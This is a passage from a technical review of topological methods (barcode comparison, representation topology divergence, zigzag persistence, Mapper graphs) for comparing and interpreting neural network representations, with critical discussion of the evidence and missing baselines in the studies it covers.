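Similarity measures can also give conflicting results for trained networks. In *Do Neural Networks Trained with Topological Features Learn Different Internal Representations?*, McGuire, Jackson and colleagues (2022) compared networks trained on images with networks trained on summaries of the images' persistence diagrams. Measured with CKA, their activations were quite different. The researchers also used model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and trains only a simple connecting layer between them. At some layers, stitching a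 summary-trained network to an image-trained one worked as well as stitching two summary-trained networks together. The activations had different shapes but still held much of the information the task required.

There is no single correct answer against which to check a new similarity measure. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such measures, describes two substitutes. One is to check whether models with more similar activations also make more similar predictions. The other is to build cases where the answer should be obvious, for example that neighbouring layers should usually be more alike than distant ones.

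### Comparing barcodes

Purvine and colleagues took the most direct topological approach: they computed a barcode for each layer and measured the distance between barcodes. They used ResNet-18, an image classifier with skip connections, and 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, keeping only the longest activation vector from each image. They compared barcodes using the sliced Wasserstein distance, a faster variant of the Wasserstein distance. It projects the points of both persistence diagrams onto a line, where pairing them in order gives the best matching, and averages the distance between the paired points over lines at many angles.

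The distances between layers formed a grid-like pattern. Earlier researchers had found a similar pattern with CKA and attributed it to the skip connections. Purvine and colleagues then applied two tests from *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021).

The specificity test checks whether a measure is largely unaffected by the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training. Purvine and colleagues trained 100 copies of the network with different seeds. They listed the distances from layer 9 of one copy to every layer of the same copy, then to every layer of another copy. The correlation between the two lists averaged about 0.907 across the 99 other copies. Averaged over every choice of starting layer, it was about 0.910, so the measure passed.

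That is good evidence that the distances are reproducible, but not that they reflect shape. If the activations in layer 3 are twice as long as those in layer 12 in every training run, and the analyst doesn't rescale them, the correlation between runs will be high even if the clouds have the same shape. Comparing the average distance between activations in each layer would show how much of the pattern comes from differences in scale, but Purvine and colleagues report no such baseline.

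The sensitivity test checks whether a measure changes when information is lost. Purvine and colleagues deleted principal components, the directions of variation that PCA finds, from a layer's activations and measured how much the barcode changed. They counted a change as detectable only if it exceeded the average distance between that layer and the same layer in the other 99 copies. How much they could delete before reaching this threshold depended heavily on the layer's depth, and they concluded that the measure fails the test, as CKA does. They suspect that keeping one vector per image partly explains the failure.

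This failure means that a small barcode distance between two layers is weak evidence that they hold the same information. The average squared distance between two points of a cloud is twice the cloud's total variance. Deleting a direction that carries 1% of the variance therefore shortens typical distances by only about 0.5%, even if that direction is the one that separates cats from dogs. A change that small could easily be less than the difference between two seeds.

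CKA can miss much larger losses. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it as very similar to CCA but with extra terms that depend on the variance in each direction. Suppose one direction carries half the variance of a cloud and 50 others carry 1% each. Deleting all 50 still leaves a CKA of 0.99 with the original cloud. The squared Procrustes distance grows by exactly the variance deleted, here half the total. In tests by Ding and colleagues, CKA and CCA often did poorly, while Procrustes distance did consistently well. Procrustes distance is therefore the most important baseline for a topological measure to beat on sensitivity, but Purvine and colleagues say they did not run a direct comparison.

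Świder (2024), in *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, used bottleneck distances on several image models and found that fine-tuning changed the barcodes of the middle and final layers more than those of the initial layers. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-IV*, followed a vision transformer through training and found that the barcodes of neighbouring layers became more alike. They warn that their point clouds, which came from a single image and had 197 points in 384 dimensions, are too sparse to recover the shape of an underlying manifold.

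### Keeping track of which point is which

A barcode doesn't record which input produced which activation. Suppose one layer places four images at the corners of a 1-by-5 rectangle, with the cat next to the dog and the car next to the truck. A later layer uses the same four positions but puts the cat next to the car and the dog next to the truck. Every image now has a different nearest neighbour, and the layer no longer groups animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles. The two barcodes are still identical because the set of positions hasn't changed, so any distance between them is zero.

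Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022) introduced Representation Topology Divergence (RTD), which avoids this by using the matching between the two clouds. For every pair of inputs, RTD takes the smaller of their distances in the two clouds. The Rips complex built from these smaller distances joins two inputs as soon as either cloud's own complex would. RTD compares this combined complex with the complex of one cloud alone and measures how much later each feature forms in the single cloud. Each delay is a bar, and the score is the total length of the bars. The result depends on which single cloud is used, so the usual score averages the results for both.

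A simplified version called RTD-lite uses only connected pieces. If w and w′ are the two tables of distances and MST is the length of the minimum spanning tree, then

RTD-lite(w, w′) = MST(w) − MST(min(w, w′)).

In the example with four images, each layer has a tree of length 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. When we take the smaller of the two layers' distances for each pair of images, the cat and the truck are each 1 away from both the dog and the car, so the tree has length 3. RTD-lite is therefore 7 − 3 = 4 in both directions. CKA also detects the change, with a score of only 0.08. Matching each image to itself across layers fixes a weakness of barcode comparison, but all the usual tools already do this.

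According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, Barannikov and colleagues divide all distances by their 90th percentile before computing representation topology divergence (RTD), and suggest averaging the score over 10 random subsets of 500 inputs. In their experiments with two image classifiers, RTD detected inputs that had shifted away from the original data. RTD between a network's activations during training and those of the finished network also fell as training went on, but almost any reasonable measure should show this. A more useful finding is that RTD between trained models correlated well with how often their predictions disagreed, though Ballester and colleagues say more experiments are needed to understand this relationship.

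### Testing RTD against CKA

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, looked for weaknesses in RTD and proposed replacements. One weakness is that RTD-lite can miss a rearrangement. Suppose four images sit at the corners of a unit square and the next layer swaps two neighbouring corners. The minimum spanning tree has length 3 in both layers, and also when it is built from the smaller of each pair's two distances, so RTD-lite is 0, although CKA is only 0.5. In a larger test, they compared a single cluster of 300 points with versions split into 2 to 12 clusters. The dissimilarity should have grown with the number of clusters, but RTD-lite fell and CKA hardly changed.

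The symmetric version, SRTD-lite, compares the tree for the smaller distances with the tree for the larger ones. In the swapped square, these trees have lengths 3 and 3.414, so the score is 0.414. SRTD-lite also followed the expected trend in the cluster test.

All these scores still grow with the number of points and the scale of the distances, so a score of 4 may mean different things in different experiments. Wang and Hu therefore also propose Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS), which uses ranks instead of lengths. It takes every edge in the minimum spanning tree of either cloud, ranks these edges by length in each cloud, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. A variant ranks the distances at which the two ends of each edge first belong to the same piece. The score lies between −1 and 1. For the cat, dog, car and truck it is −1, because the short edges in one layer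 are the long edges in the other.

Wang and Hu compared these measures with CKA on ten small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Under NTS, CKA and RSA, neighbouring layers were the most similar, and similarity declined smoothly as layers got further apart. This pattern did not hold under SRTD-lite, where the first layer could score as closer to the last layer than a middle layer did. That contradicts the common-sense expectation that *ReSi* uses as a test. Wang and Hu attribute the result to the lack of a proper normalisation.

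The topological measures showed a sharp break at the final pooling layer, which combines information from the whole image, but CKA did not. Wang and Hu regard this break as a functional change that CKA misses. They may be right, but the experiment has no independent measure of how large the change should appear.

The researchers also applied NTS and CKA to 17 language models, using the last-token activations for 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. At the sixth layer, most pairs of models outside the Llama family had CKA scores above 0.8, so CKA barely distinguished the families. NTS scores were more spread out. One model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 made by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. NTS detected the relationship between these two models, but CKA gave them a surprisingly low score.

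This is the best evidence so far that practitioners can learn something from a topological comparison that they cannot learn from CKA, but it has limits. Wang and Hu chose the sixth layer because it separated the models best, and they rescaled each coordinate before computing NTS. If they did not also rescale the coordinates for CKA, that might explain part of the difference, since a few coordinates with very large variance can dominate CKA. NTS also does not measure loops or voids. It is a rank correlation over the edges of two minimum spanning trees, so it is closely related to RSA, which already gave a similar smooth pattern for the image classifiers.

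### Following a loop from layer to layer

Comparing layers two at a time doesn't show how many layers a particular feature lasts through. A loop in layer 10 and a loop in layer 20 may involve the same inputs or completely different ones. Ordinary persistent homology can't follow a loop through the layers because it needs complexes that only grow, whereas links between activations both appear and disappear as data pass through a network.

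Zigzag persistence allows both. The idea is to place the intersection of two neighbouring layers between them. If K₁, K₂ and K₃ are the complexes of three successive layers, the sequence is

K₁ ⊇ K₁ ∩ K₂ ⊆ K₂ ⊇ K₂ ∩ K₃ ⊆ K₃.

Each intersection contains only the links and triangles that both layers share, so a hole can be followed through it from one layer to the next. The result is again a barcode, but birth and death are layer numbers instead of distances.

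For example, suppose the links between four prompts form an empty square in layer 10. If layer 11 has the same four links, the loop continues. The loop dies if a link is missing or if layer 11 adds a diagonal, which splits the square into two filled triangles. If a missing link returns in layer 12, a new loop is born, so a brief interruption turns one long bar into two short ones.

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, applied this method to four older open models with 32 layers each: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They recorded each prompt's last-token activation at every layer, linked each activation to its four nearest neighbours, and filled in triangles and higher simplices as in a Rips complex. They chose four neighbours because this gave the most holes, and they focused on loops, which were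 by far the most common kind. Most of their results come from 16 sets of 500 prompts.

Their main statistic, inter-layer persistence, is the share of loops in one layer that persist without interruption to another. If layer 10 has 200 loops and 50 of them last until layer 15, the value for that pair is 0.25. They then average the values over all the other layers, giving more weight to nearby layers to emphasise short-lived loops or to distant layers to emphasise long-lived ones.

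Gardinazzi and colleagues describe four phases:

- In the early layers, many loops form and soon disappear, so prompts change neighbours quickly.
- In the middle layers, new loops are the most likely to last.
- In the middle to late layers, fewer short-lived loops form, and many of those from the middle layers are still there.
- In the last two or three layers, many new loops form and old ones disappear, as the model prepares its output.

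They found broadly the same pattern with other datasets and with models of up to 70 billion parameters. When they shuffled the words within each prompt, the births of short-lived loops hardly changed, but inter-layer persistence fell in the second half of the model. The later stability therefore depends partly on coherent text, unlike the early rearrangement.

Linking each of 500 points to four neighbours produces at least 1,000 edges. Connecting all the points takes only 499, so the graph has at least 501 independent cycles before any triangles are filled in, whatever the shape of the data. Most loops are therefore small and arise by chance from which prompts are neighbours, and their persistence mainly measures how stable those neighbour relations are. A much simpler statistic, the share of nearest-neighbour links that survive from one layer to another, should capture much of the same pattern,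 but Gardinazzi and colleagues do not report it as a baseline.

In a smaller example, Gardinazzi and colleagues used zigzag persistence to follow specific loops through the layers of Mistral. They gave the model twelve prompts asking which month comes four months after a given one, and linked each activation to its two nearest neighbours. At the token for the given month, a loop lasted from layer 5 to layer 14. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, another lasted from layer 21 to layer 32. The barcode shows the layers at which each loop exists, but not whether the model uses it.

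### Choosing layers to remove

If the relations between prompts barely change over a stretch of layers, those layers may be doing little, and removing them would make the model smaller and faster. Gardinazzi and colleagues first tested this by removing blocks of five adjacent layers from different parts of the model. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, removing early layers lowered accuracy almost to chance. Removing layers after the middle had little effect, but removing the last few caused another drop.

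They then turned the statistic into a pruning rule that removes every layer whose inter-layer persistence for short-lived loops is within 10% of the maximum. They compared it with two simpler criteria from other researchers, based on how similar activations are before and after a layer or block of layers. They set both criteria to remove as many layers as the zigzag rule did, and the two criteria gave the same layers as each other. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the full model, after zigzag pruning, and after pruning with the simpler criteria. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending to a passage.

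| Model | Layers removed: zigzag | Layers removed: simpler | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20–27 | 21–28 | 45.7 / 37.4 / 44.0 | 58.5 / 44.7 / 42.8 | 74.4 / 68.7 / 67.7 |
| Llama 3 | 20–28 | 20–28 | 65.1 / 53.4 / 53.4 | 61.4 / 41.6 / 41.6 | 77.1 / 70.0 / 70.0 |
| Mistral | 20–29 | 19–28 | 62.4 / 53.2 / 38.2 | 62.8 / 36.7 / 34.5 | 77.4 / 66.5 / 63.8 |
| Pythia | 19–29 | 18–28 | not tested | 49.7 / 31.4 / 35.0 | 63.3 / 55.7 / 58.1 |

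Gardinazzi and colleagues call the results comparable, which is fair. For Llama 3, the methods chose the same layers. In the table's eight other comparisons, zigzag pruning did better in five and worse in three. On three further benchmarks in the paper, it did better in three comparisons and worse in four, bringing the total to eight better and seven worse.

The largest differences between the methods come from a single layer. For Mistral, the zigzag rule removed layer 29 and kept layer 19, while the simpler criteria did the opposite, and the zigzag version scored 15 percentage points higher on MMLU. For Pythia, the zigzag block was also one layer later, but it did worse on both tests in the table. The results therefore do not suggest that the zigzag rule is generally better at finding the right boundary. Both kinds of pruning also did considerable damage. Mistral's score on HellaSwag fell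 from 62.8% to less than 37% with either method, and guessing among the four possible answers would give 25%.

The zigzag rule determines how many layers to prune as well as which ones, but the number depends on the 10% threshold, and the simpler criteria could use a threshold too. The simpler criteria also need far less computation, because they only compare each activation with its own later version. Gardinazzi and colleagues report that the zigzag calculation took about two hours on a server processor for 10,000 prompts, with ten neighbours each and holes of up to ten dimensions. The published results do not justify the extra computation for pruning.

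## Do topological maps help practitioners understand a model?

To understand a model, a practitioner usually needs to see which inputs belong together, but a barcode summarises the point cloud as a whole. The Mapper algorithm, which Gurjeet Singh, Facundo Mémoli and Gunnar Carlsson introduced in 2007, draws the cloud as a graph whose nodes are groups of similar points. Interactive tools let users click on a node to see the images or sentences it represents. Researchers have drawn such maps of weights, activations and SAE features. Many of the maps look meaningful, but it is harder to tell whether they depend on the chosen settings and whether a simpler method would have found the same patterns.

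### How Mapper draws a graph

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a filter function, which gives every point a single number, such as its height or its distance from the origin.
2. Cover the range of these numbers with overlapping intervals.
3. Take the points whose numbers fall in one interval and cluster them, using the original distances. Do this for every interval. Each cluster becomes a node.
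4. Join two nodes with an edge if their clusters share a point, which can happen because the intervals overlap.

Purvine and colleagues illustrate the method with two nested circles, using height as the filter and five intervals. If the circles have the same centre and radii of 2 and 0.75, and each interval overlaps the next by a quarter of its length, the intervals run from −2 to −1, −1.25 to −0.25, −0.5 to 0.5, 0.25 to 1.25, and 1 to 2.

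The lowest interval contains one arc, the bottom of the outer circle. The second contains three: the left and right sides of the outer circle and the bottom of the inner one. The middle interval contains four arcs, and the top two intervals mirror the bottom two, so the graph has 1 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 12 nodes. Each arc shares points with the arcs that continue it in the next interval, which gives 12 edges. These form a ring of eight nodes and a separate ring of four, correctly representing the two circles in the data.

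Different settings produce different pictures of the same circles. The results in the table hold if the points are very close together and the clustering step joins any two points within the given radius.

| Filter | Intervals | Overlap | Clustering radius | Nodes | Edges | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 5 | 25% | 0.3 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Height | 3 | 25% | 0.3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Height | 2 | 25% | 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
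| Height | 5 | none | 0.3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Height | 5 | 25% | 1.2 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Height | 5 | 25% | 1.3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Distance from centre | 5 | 25% | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With three intervals, the whole inner circle fits inside the middle one and becomes a single node, so its loop disappears. A clustering radius of 1.2 joins the two sides of the inner circle, and a radius of 1.3 joins the two circles to each other. If the overlap exceeds half an interval, intervals two apart also share points, and the extra edges form triangles that correspond to nothing in the data.

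Too many intervals can also break the graph. The activation studies discussed below use DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and discards isolated ones. Their settings require at least five points in a neighbourhood for a region to count as dense. If neighbouring points on the circles are 0.1 apart and there are 40 intervals, most intervals contain only one or two points from each side of the outer circle. DBSCAN discards these points, leaving only small groups at the top and bottom of each circle.

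The table's last row is the most relevant to neural networks because the same studies use an activation's length (its distance from the origin) as the filter. All points on a circle centered on the origin have the same length, so each circle falls into one interval and becomes one node, and neither loop appears in the graph.

### Edge detectors on a circle

The clearest finding from Mapper is about weights. A neuron in an early layer of an image model responds to a small patch of pixels, so its weights form a small picture of the pattern it detects. Carlsson's *Using Topological Data Analysis to Understand the Behavior of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes his work with Rickard Gabrielsson on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained the network many times, collected the first-layer weight pictures as a point cloud, and kept only the points in dense regions.

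The Mapper graph of these points was a ring. The pictures around it show edges between light and dark that turn gradually through every direction, with more of them near horizontal and vertical. The barcode of the same points also had a long loop, which suggests that Mapper's settings did not create the ring. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had detectors for lines as well as edges. Carlsson points out that small patches of natural photographs follow the same pattern, and that neurons in the visual cortex of mammals detect similar edges and lines.

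Gabrielsson and Carlsson also tracked the weights during training. The first layer's weights formed a ring within a few hundred steps and then a more complicated pattern. A ring appeared later in the second layer, and Carlsson hypothesizes that this layer had begun detecting edges instead of the first. In VGG16, a larger network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, layers 2 and 3 had rings of edge detectors, layer 4 added lines, and later layers added crossings and bull's-eyes.

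These results are easy to interpret, but finding the ring doesn't require topology. An ideal edge detector at angle θ is cos θ times a left-to-right gradient plus sin θ times a bottom-to-top gradient, so all such detectors lie on a flat circle that an ordinary plot along the two gradients would also show. Topological methods are more useful when the data include line detectors as well as edge detectors, because the pattern then consists of several intersecting circles that do not fit in a plane. Because the analysis keeps only dense points, the ring describes only the most common detectors.

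Carlsson suggests that such graphs may help people debug vision systems in drones and self-driving cars, but he gives no example of a fault found with one.

### Branches in image classifiers

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) applied Mapper to activations and built an interactive viewer for the graphs. They ran 300,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 1,000 classes, through InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. For each image they kept the activation at one random position. They divided the range of activation lengths into 70 intervals and made graphs for nine layers, using several interval overlaps and clustering radii. To help users interpret a node, the viewer shows example photographs and a synthetic image that would produce similar activations.

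In one of the middle layers, a node of 381 activations joins two branches. One branch leads to the legs of dogs and horses, and the other leads to pictures that contain human faces. The node's most common classes are the seemingly unrelated rugby balls, Indian elephants and wigs. Rugby photographs show both legs and faces, so it makes sense that they sit where the branches meet. Another graph separates birds' faces from those of mammals, and a third contains a loop of six nodes that show different parts of furry animals, such as ears, noses and eyes.

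This is the strongest argument for using Mapper for exploration. The legs and faces do not correspond to the class labels, so an analyst might not have thought to look for them. Rathore and colleagues highlighted the same activations in t-SNE and UMAP maps of the layer and found them scattered throughout both. A PCA plot of all 300,000 activations didn't show the branches either.

PCA applied only to the activations in the two branches placed the legs and faces along two distinct directions. When the researchers applied PCA to about 86,000 activations in the surrounding region, those from the branches stood out from their neighbours, and they concluded that the split was not spurious. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Mapper had already selected these activations for being close together in the original space. Still, it suggests that practitioners could sensibly use Mapper to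 find a region worth examining and a simpler plot to see what is there.

The choice of examples is another weakness. Rathore and colleagues also studied the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where they found one branch point between horses and deer and another between frogs and cats. The horse–deer graph uses 40 intervals with 20% overlap, and the frog–cat graph uses 100 intervals with 40% overlap. These examples do not show whether either branch point would still appear under the other's settings.

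They interpret the horse–deer graph as showing the layer where the network begins to distinguish the two animals, because no earlier layer has such a clear branch. But Mapper clusters by distance, so it could miss an earlier separation along a direction with little variance.

### Would a simpler method show the same classes?

Purvine and colleagues made the method more systematic. They used ResNet-18 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They tuned the number of intervals (40), the overlap (25%) and DBSCAN's minimum number of points (five) by hand. To choose the clustering radius, they sorted the distances from each activation to its fifth-nearest neighbour and looked for a bend in the curve. Each node in their graphs is a pie chart of the class labels of its activations.

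At layer 16, the last convolutional layer, the graph has a centre of short activations with mixed labels and branches of longer activations, each branch mostly from a single class. The branches are less distinct in earlier layers. The pattern at layer 16 was similar whether the researchers used one random position per image or every position, and it remained when they added a small amount of noise to the images. They found similar branches in the last layers of four image classifiers on ten ImageNet classes.

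Part of this pattern follows from the method. Two activations of length r can't be more than 2r apart. For random positions at layer 16, the clustering radius was 8.71, so any two activations shorter than about 4.35 were close enough to join, whatever their classes. We should therefore expect a mixed centre if there are enough short activations. The method does not force the longer activations to separate by class, so the single-class branches do reflect something about the network.

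A natural baseline would be a linear probe, a simple classifier that an analyst trains on one layer's activations and tests on new images. It separates classes with flat boundaries. ResNet-18 already contains such a classifier, because it averages the last convolutional layer's activations over all positions and applies a linear layer to the result. The version that Rathore and colleagues trained was 93.24% accurate on CIFAR-10, which implies that flat boundaries separate most images by class at that depth. A Mapper graph of the last layer adds little to this.

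For earlier layers, analysts could compare probe accuracy directly, without choosing intervals or judging branches by eye. Purvine and colleagues did not run a probe or an ordinary clustering of the whole layer, but they reported that branches appeared one layer earlier, at layer 15, when they selected activations from the foreground of each image. Ballester and colleagues comment that the experiments do not make this evident, which shows how hard it can be to agree on what a graph looks like.

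To rely less on visual judgement, Purvine and colleagues introduced a purity score. A node containing points from c classes has a purity of 1/c. A point's purity is the average over all the nodes that contain it, and a class's purity is the average over all its points. Purity generally rose with depth, and the highest value for any class was just under 0.6.

The purity score ignores proportions, so a node with 99 cats and one dog scores 0.5, the same as a node with 50 of each. The score also depends on node size. If ten classes are equally common and labels are random, a node of 500 activations will almost certainly contain all ten classes and score 0.1, while a node of five can't score below 0.2. A layer whose activations break into smaller nodes can therefore score higher without separating its classes any better. Purvine and colleagues could have checked for this by shuffling the labels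 and recomputing the score on the same graphs, but they report no such baseline.

### Graphs of language-model features

For language models, proponents of Mapper have mostly turned from activations to SAE features. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 essay that concedes the limits of raw weights and activations, comes from Carlsson's group at BluelightAI, which sells topological software. The essay uses the company's program Cobalt, which runs a variant of Mapper, to draw a graph of features that OpenAI extracted from GPT-2 small. Each node is a group of features with high cosine similarity, labelled with the words that most often activate them.

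*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a path of three nodes in this graph. The first contains phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with", the second contains verbs such as "connect" and "belong", and the third contains phrases such as "according to" and "access to". The essay interprets the path as a progression from conceptual relationships to increasingly explicit ones. A simpler interpretation is that the nodes are related by grammar, since the outer two contain phrases that end in "to" or "with" and the middle one contains verbs that often come before those words. The graph is consistent with both interpretations, and the essay includes no test to distinguish them.

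Jakob Hansen of BluelightAI later shared a notebook for drawing similar graphs and reported a more useful discovery. The graph placed together a large group of features that respond to the previous token in the text. Language models had written descriptions of these features, most of which were wrong. This is the clearest case of a topological map exposing an error, although the error was in the labels and not in GPT-2. Hansen suspected that the features might all belong to a single attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, but had not yet checked. He also didn't compare the graph with an ordinary clustering of the features, which might have grouped them too.

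*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of mapper called ball mapper, which needs no filter, intervals or separate clustering step. Ball mapper chooses some of the data points as centres so that balls of a given radius around them cover all the data. Each ball becomes a node, and an edge connects two nodes if their balls share a point. The main setting is the radius, which the paper's tool shrinks automatically until no node contains more than a maximum number of features (five by default).

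One topological mapping tool has been applied to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with about 65,000 sparse autoencoder features per layer. A map of all these features would be unreadable, so users start from a list of concepts, such as animals or academic subjects, and the tool retrieves the features whose written descriptions match. One node contains features for sugar, honey and bees, and so connects food with animals. A path leads from mathematics to computer science. Two features about music albums are nearest neighbours in the original space but not in a UMAP map of the same layer.

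That last example shows a distortion in UMAP, but a list of each feature's nearest neighbours would avoid it without a graph. The tool already shows the three nearest features when a user clicks on one. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the quality of the automatic descriptions. The mislabelled group in GPT-2 shows why this matters in practice: a feature with the wrong description may never appear in a search for the concept it represents.

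### The Qwen3 explorer

In December 2025, BluelightAI released a public explorer for two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Its features come from cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs. A transcoder feature can contribute to the computations of several later layers, which lets an analyst trace connections between features. BluelightAI's *Introducing Cross-Layer Transcoders for Qwen3* presents the explorer as a way to study features, trace activations and view topological graphs from Cobalt.

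BluelightAI's *Mapping Concept Evolution* explains how the company uses these graphs. An analyst selects a group of two to five features from a graph in which each node contains features that tend to activate together. The program averages the group's encoder vectors, which determine when its features activate, and searches earlier layers for the features that feed most strongly into that average. One example starts with three features in layer 12 that respond to exceptions, the error signals in computer programs. In layer 11, the search found features for fixing problems; in layer 10, for checking results; and in layer 9, for mild and severe medical conditions.

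BluelightAI interprets this as a concept developing from medical severity to software errors. But only the choice of the target group uses topology; the rest relies on the transcoder's weights. A strong weight also does not show that the earlier feature affects the model's output on real text. Researchers could test this by switching off the severity feature while the model processes code and measuring whether the exception features change, but the company reports no such experiment.

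The company argues that traditional clustering forces data into rigid groups, whereas its graphs show features in transition between concepts, but it does not compare the two. The claimed advantage needs to be tested against clustering methods that allow groups to overlap and against hierarchical clustering, which shows groups at many sizes. Carlsson's launch post, *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family*, says the graphs could help researchers trace connections between whole groups of features, but leaves this to future work.

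### HOLE and ordinary clustering

The tool that Athreya and Rosen (2025) present in *HOLE* doesn't use Mapper. It tracks only the connected pieces of the Rips complex, which they acknowledge is formally equivalent to single-linkage clustering. They leave out loops and voids because they have not found a case where these help to interpret a classifier. The tool shows how clusters merge as the distance threshold grows, using flow diagrams, coloured regions on a PCA plot, and a table of distances with a clustering tree beside it.

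It selects the distance at which the clusters best match the true classes. If there are N inputs, C₁, C₂ and so on are the clusters, and T₁, T₂ and so on are the classes, the two measures are

purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ |Cₖ ∩ Tⱼ|

homogeneity = (1/N) Σⱼ maxₖ |Tⱼ ∩ Cₖ|.

The tool maximises 0.7 times purity plus 0.3 times homogeneity. Purity here is the share of inputs that belong to the majority class of their cluster, so it takes proportions into account, unlike the score for Mapper graphs. Homogeneity is low if a class is scattered over many clusters.

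The main test used 200 CIFAR-10 images, 20 from each class, and a vision transformer with 96% accuracy. The table shows averages over three sets of images.

| Layer | Clusters | Homogeneity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 197 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 159 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Clusters that match the classes appear only in the last two layers, much like the late branches in the Mapper graphs of ResNet-18. This suggests that ordinary clustering would have shown a similar trend in ResNet-18, although these clusters come from a different network.

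Early layers may contain information about the classes despite their low homogeneity. If every image forms its own cluster, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05, so the combined score is 0.715. In layers 0 to 6, single-linkage clustering did little better than leaving almost every image in its own cluster. A linear probe might still separate the classes in these layers. It would also be a more direct way to choose a layer for another task, a use that Athreya and Rosen propose for their maps.

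The number of clusters also depends strongly on the sample. At layer 11, the tool found 23 clusters with 250 images, 138 with 500 and 464 with 2,000, while accuracy stayed near 96%. Across ten sets of 200 images, the number ranged from 18 to 52. After the tool removed small clusters, 9 or 10 remained in every set, close to the number of classes, which is ten. The main groups are therefore reproducible, but the total number of clusters is not a property of the model.

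Athreya and Rosen then tested whether the tool can detect damage that doesn't show up in accuracy. They compressed the model by storing its weights as 8-bit integers, which lowered accuracy from 96% to 94%. Homogeneity fell by 0.10 at layer 10, to 0.61, and by 0.05 at layer 11, to 0.80. They conclude that compression damages the arrangement of the classes more than one would expect from the loss of accuracy. But the uncompressed model's average homogeneity at layer 10 was 0.77 in their first experiment and 0.71 in this one. That difference of 0.06 for the same model is more than half the supposed effect of compression at that layer. Comparing both versions on the same images would reduce this problem, but three sets of 200 images are still a small basis for the claim.

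In another test, they added noise to the images. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 68.3%, the number of clusters at layer 11 rose from 33 to 128, and the average share of a class in its largest cluster fell from 0.87 to 0.37. They call this share an "accuracy-free indicator" of damage, but calculating it requires the true labels, and anyone with those labels can calculate accuracy directly. The clusters do add a description of the damage, showing that the classes broke into fragments rather than merging with each other.

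### Who has used these tools?

To show that a map helps people understand a model, researchers would have to give people the map and measure what they learn. The table summarises what each project reports.

| Project | Compared with | People who tried it | Fault found or fixed in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsson's weight graphs | Barcodes and patterns in natural images | No user test | Debugging suggested as a future use |
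| TopoAct | t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, by eye | A language researcher at the same university explored BERT, an early language model | Diagnosis and repair suggested as uses |
| Purvine and colleagues' Mapper graphs | Other ways of selecting activations | No user test | None |
| BluelightAI's GPT-2 graph | Nothing | Hansen, a researcher at the company | Wrong descriptions of features, but no fault in the model |
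| Yan and colleagues' ball mapper | UMAP, on selected examples | No user test | None |
| BluelightAI's Qwen3 explorer | Nothing | No user test | None |
| HOLE | No rival method | No user test | None |

The language researcher who worked with Rathore and colleagues used TopoAct to generate hypotheses about BERT. This is a realistic task, but a collaborator's experience of using a tool with its developers doesn't show whether a newcomer would do better with it than with a list of clusters. In a more informative experiment, researchers would train a classifier to have a hidden fault, such as reliance on a watermark that appears on every training photograph of one class. Some participants would look for the fault with a Mapper graph and others with a clustering tree of the same activations, and the researchers would compare how many in each group found it. There seems to be no published study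 of this kind.

There is also little evidence that people outside the developers' own circles use these tools. Bei Wang of the University of Utah co-wrote TopoAct, the Purvine study and the ball-mapper paper. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* cites two more Mapper tools for language models that she co-wrote, TopoBERT (2023) and Explainable Mapper (2025). Athreya and Rosen also work at Utah, and most of the remaining projects come from Carlsson and his collaborators.

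Lack of access is probably not the main reason. TopoAct has a public demonstration and open code, and the ball-mapper tool's code is also open. Cobalt is proprietary, but Hansen notes that the Qwen3 transcoders are freely available and work with an existing open library for tracing circuits. Other researchers can therefore study the features without using the topological graphs.

The problem that these maps address is still open. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) observes that people can examine only a small fraction of SAE features by hand and have no principled way to organise or survey the full set. It proposes Concept Explorer, a browser that arranges features in a hierarchy of neighbourhoods, which users can explore from broad groups down to single features. Nobody appears to have tested it against a Mapper graph on the same task.

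## Does a language model use the loops in its activations?

The claim that a language model has a loop for the days of the week can mean three things. The activations may form a loop. The loop may also encode the day, so that its points run in order from Monday to Sunday. And the model may use the loop, so that moving an activation from Monday's place to Thursday's changes the model's answer to match. Persistent homology can show only that the loop exists. To show that it encodes the day, an analyst has to know which day each point came from. To show that the model uses it, the analyst has to change activations while the model runs.

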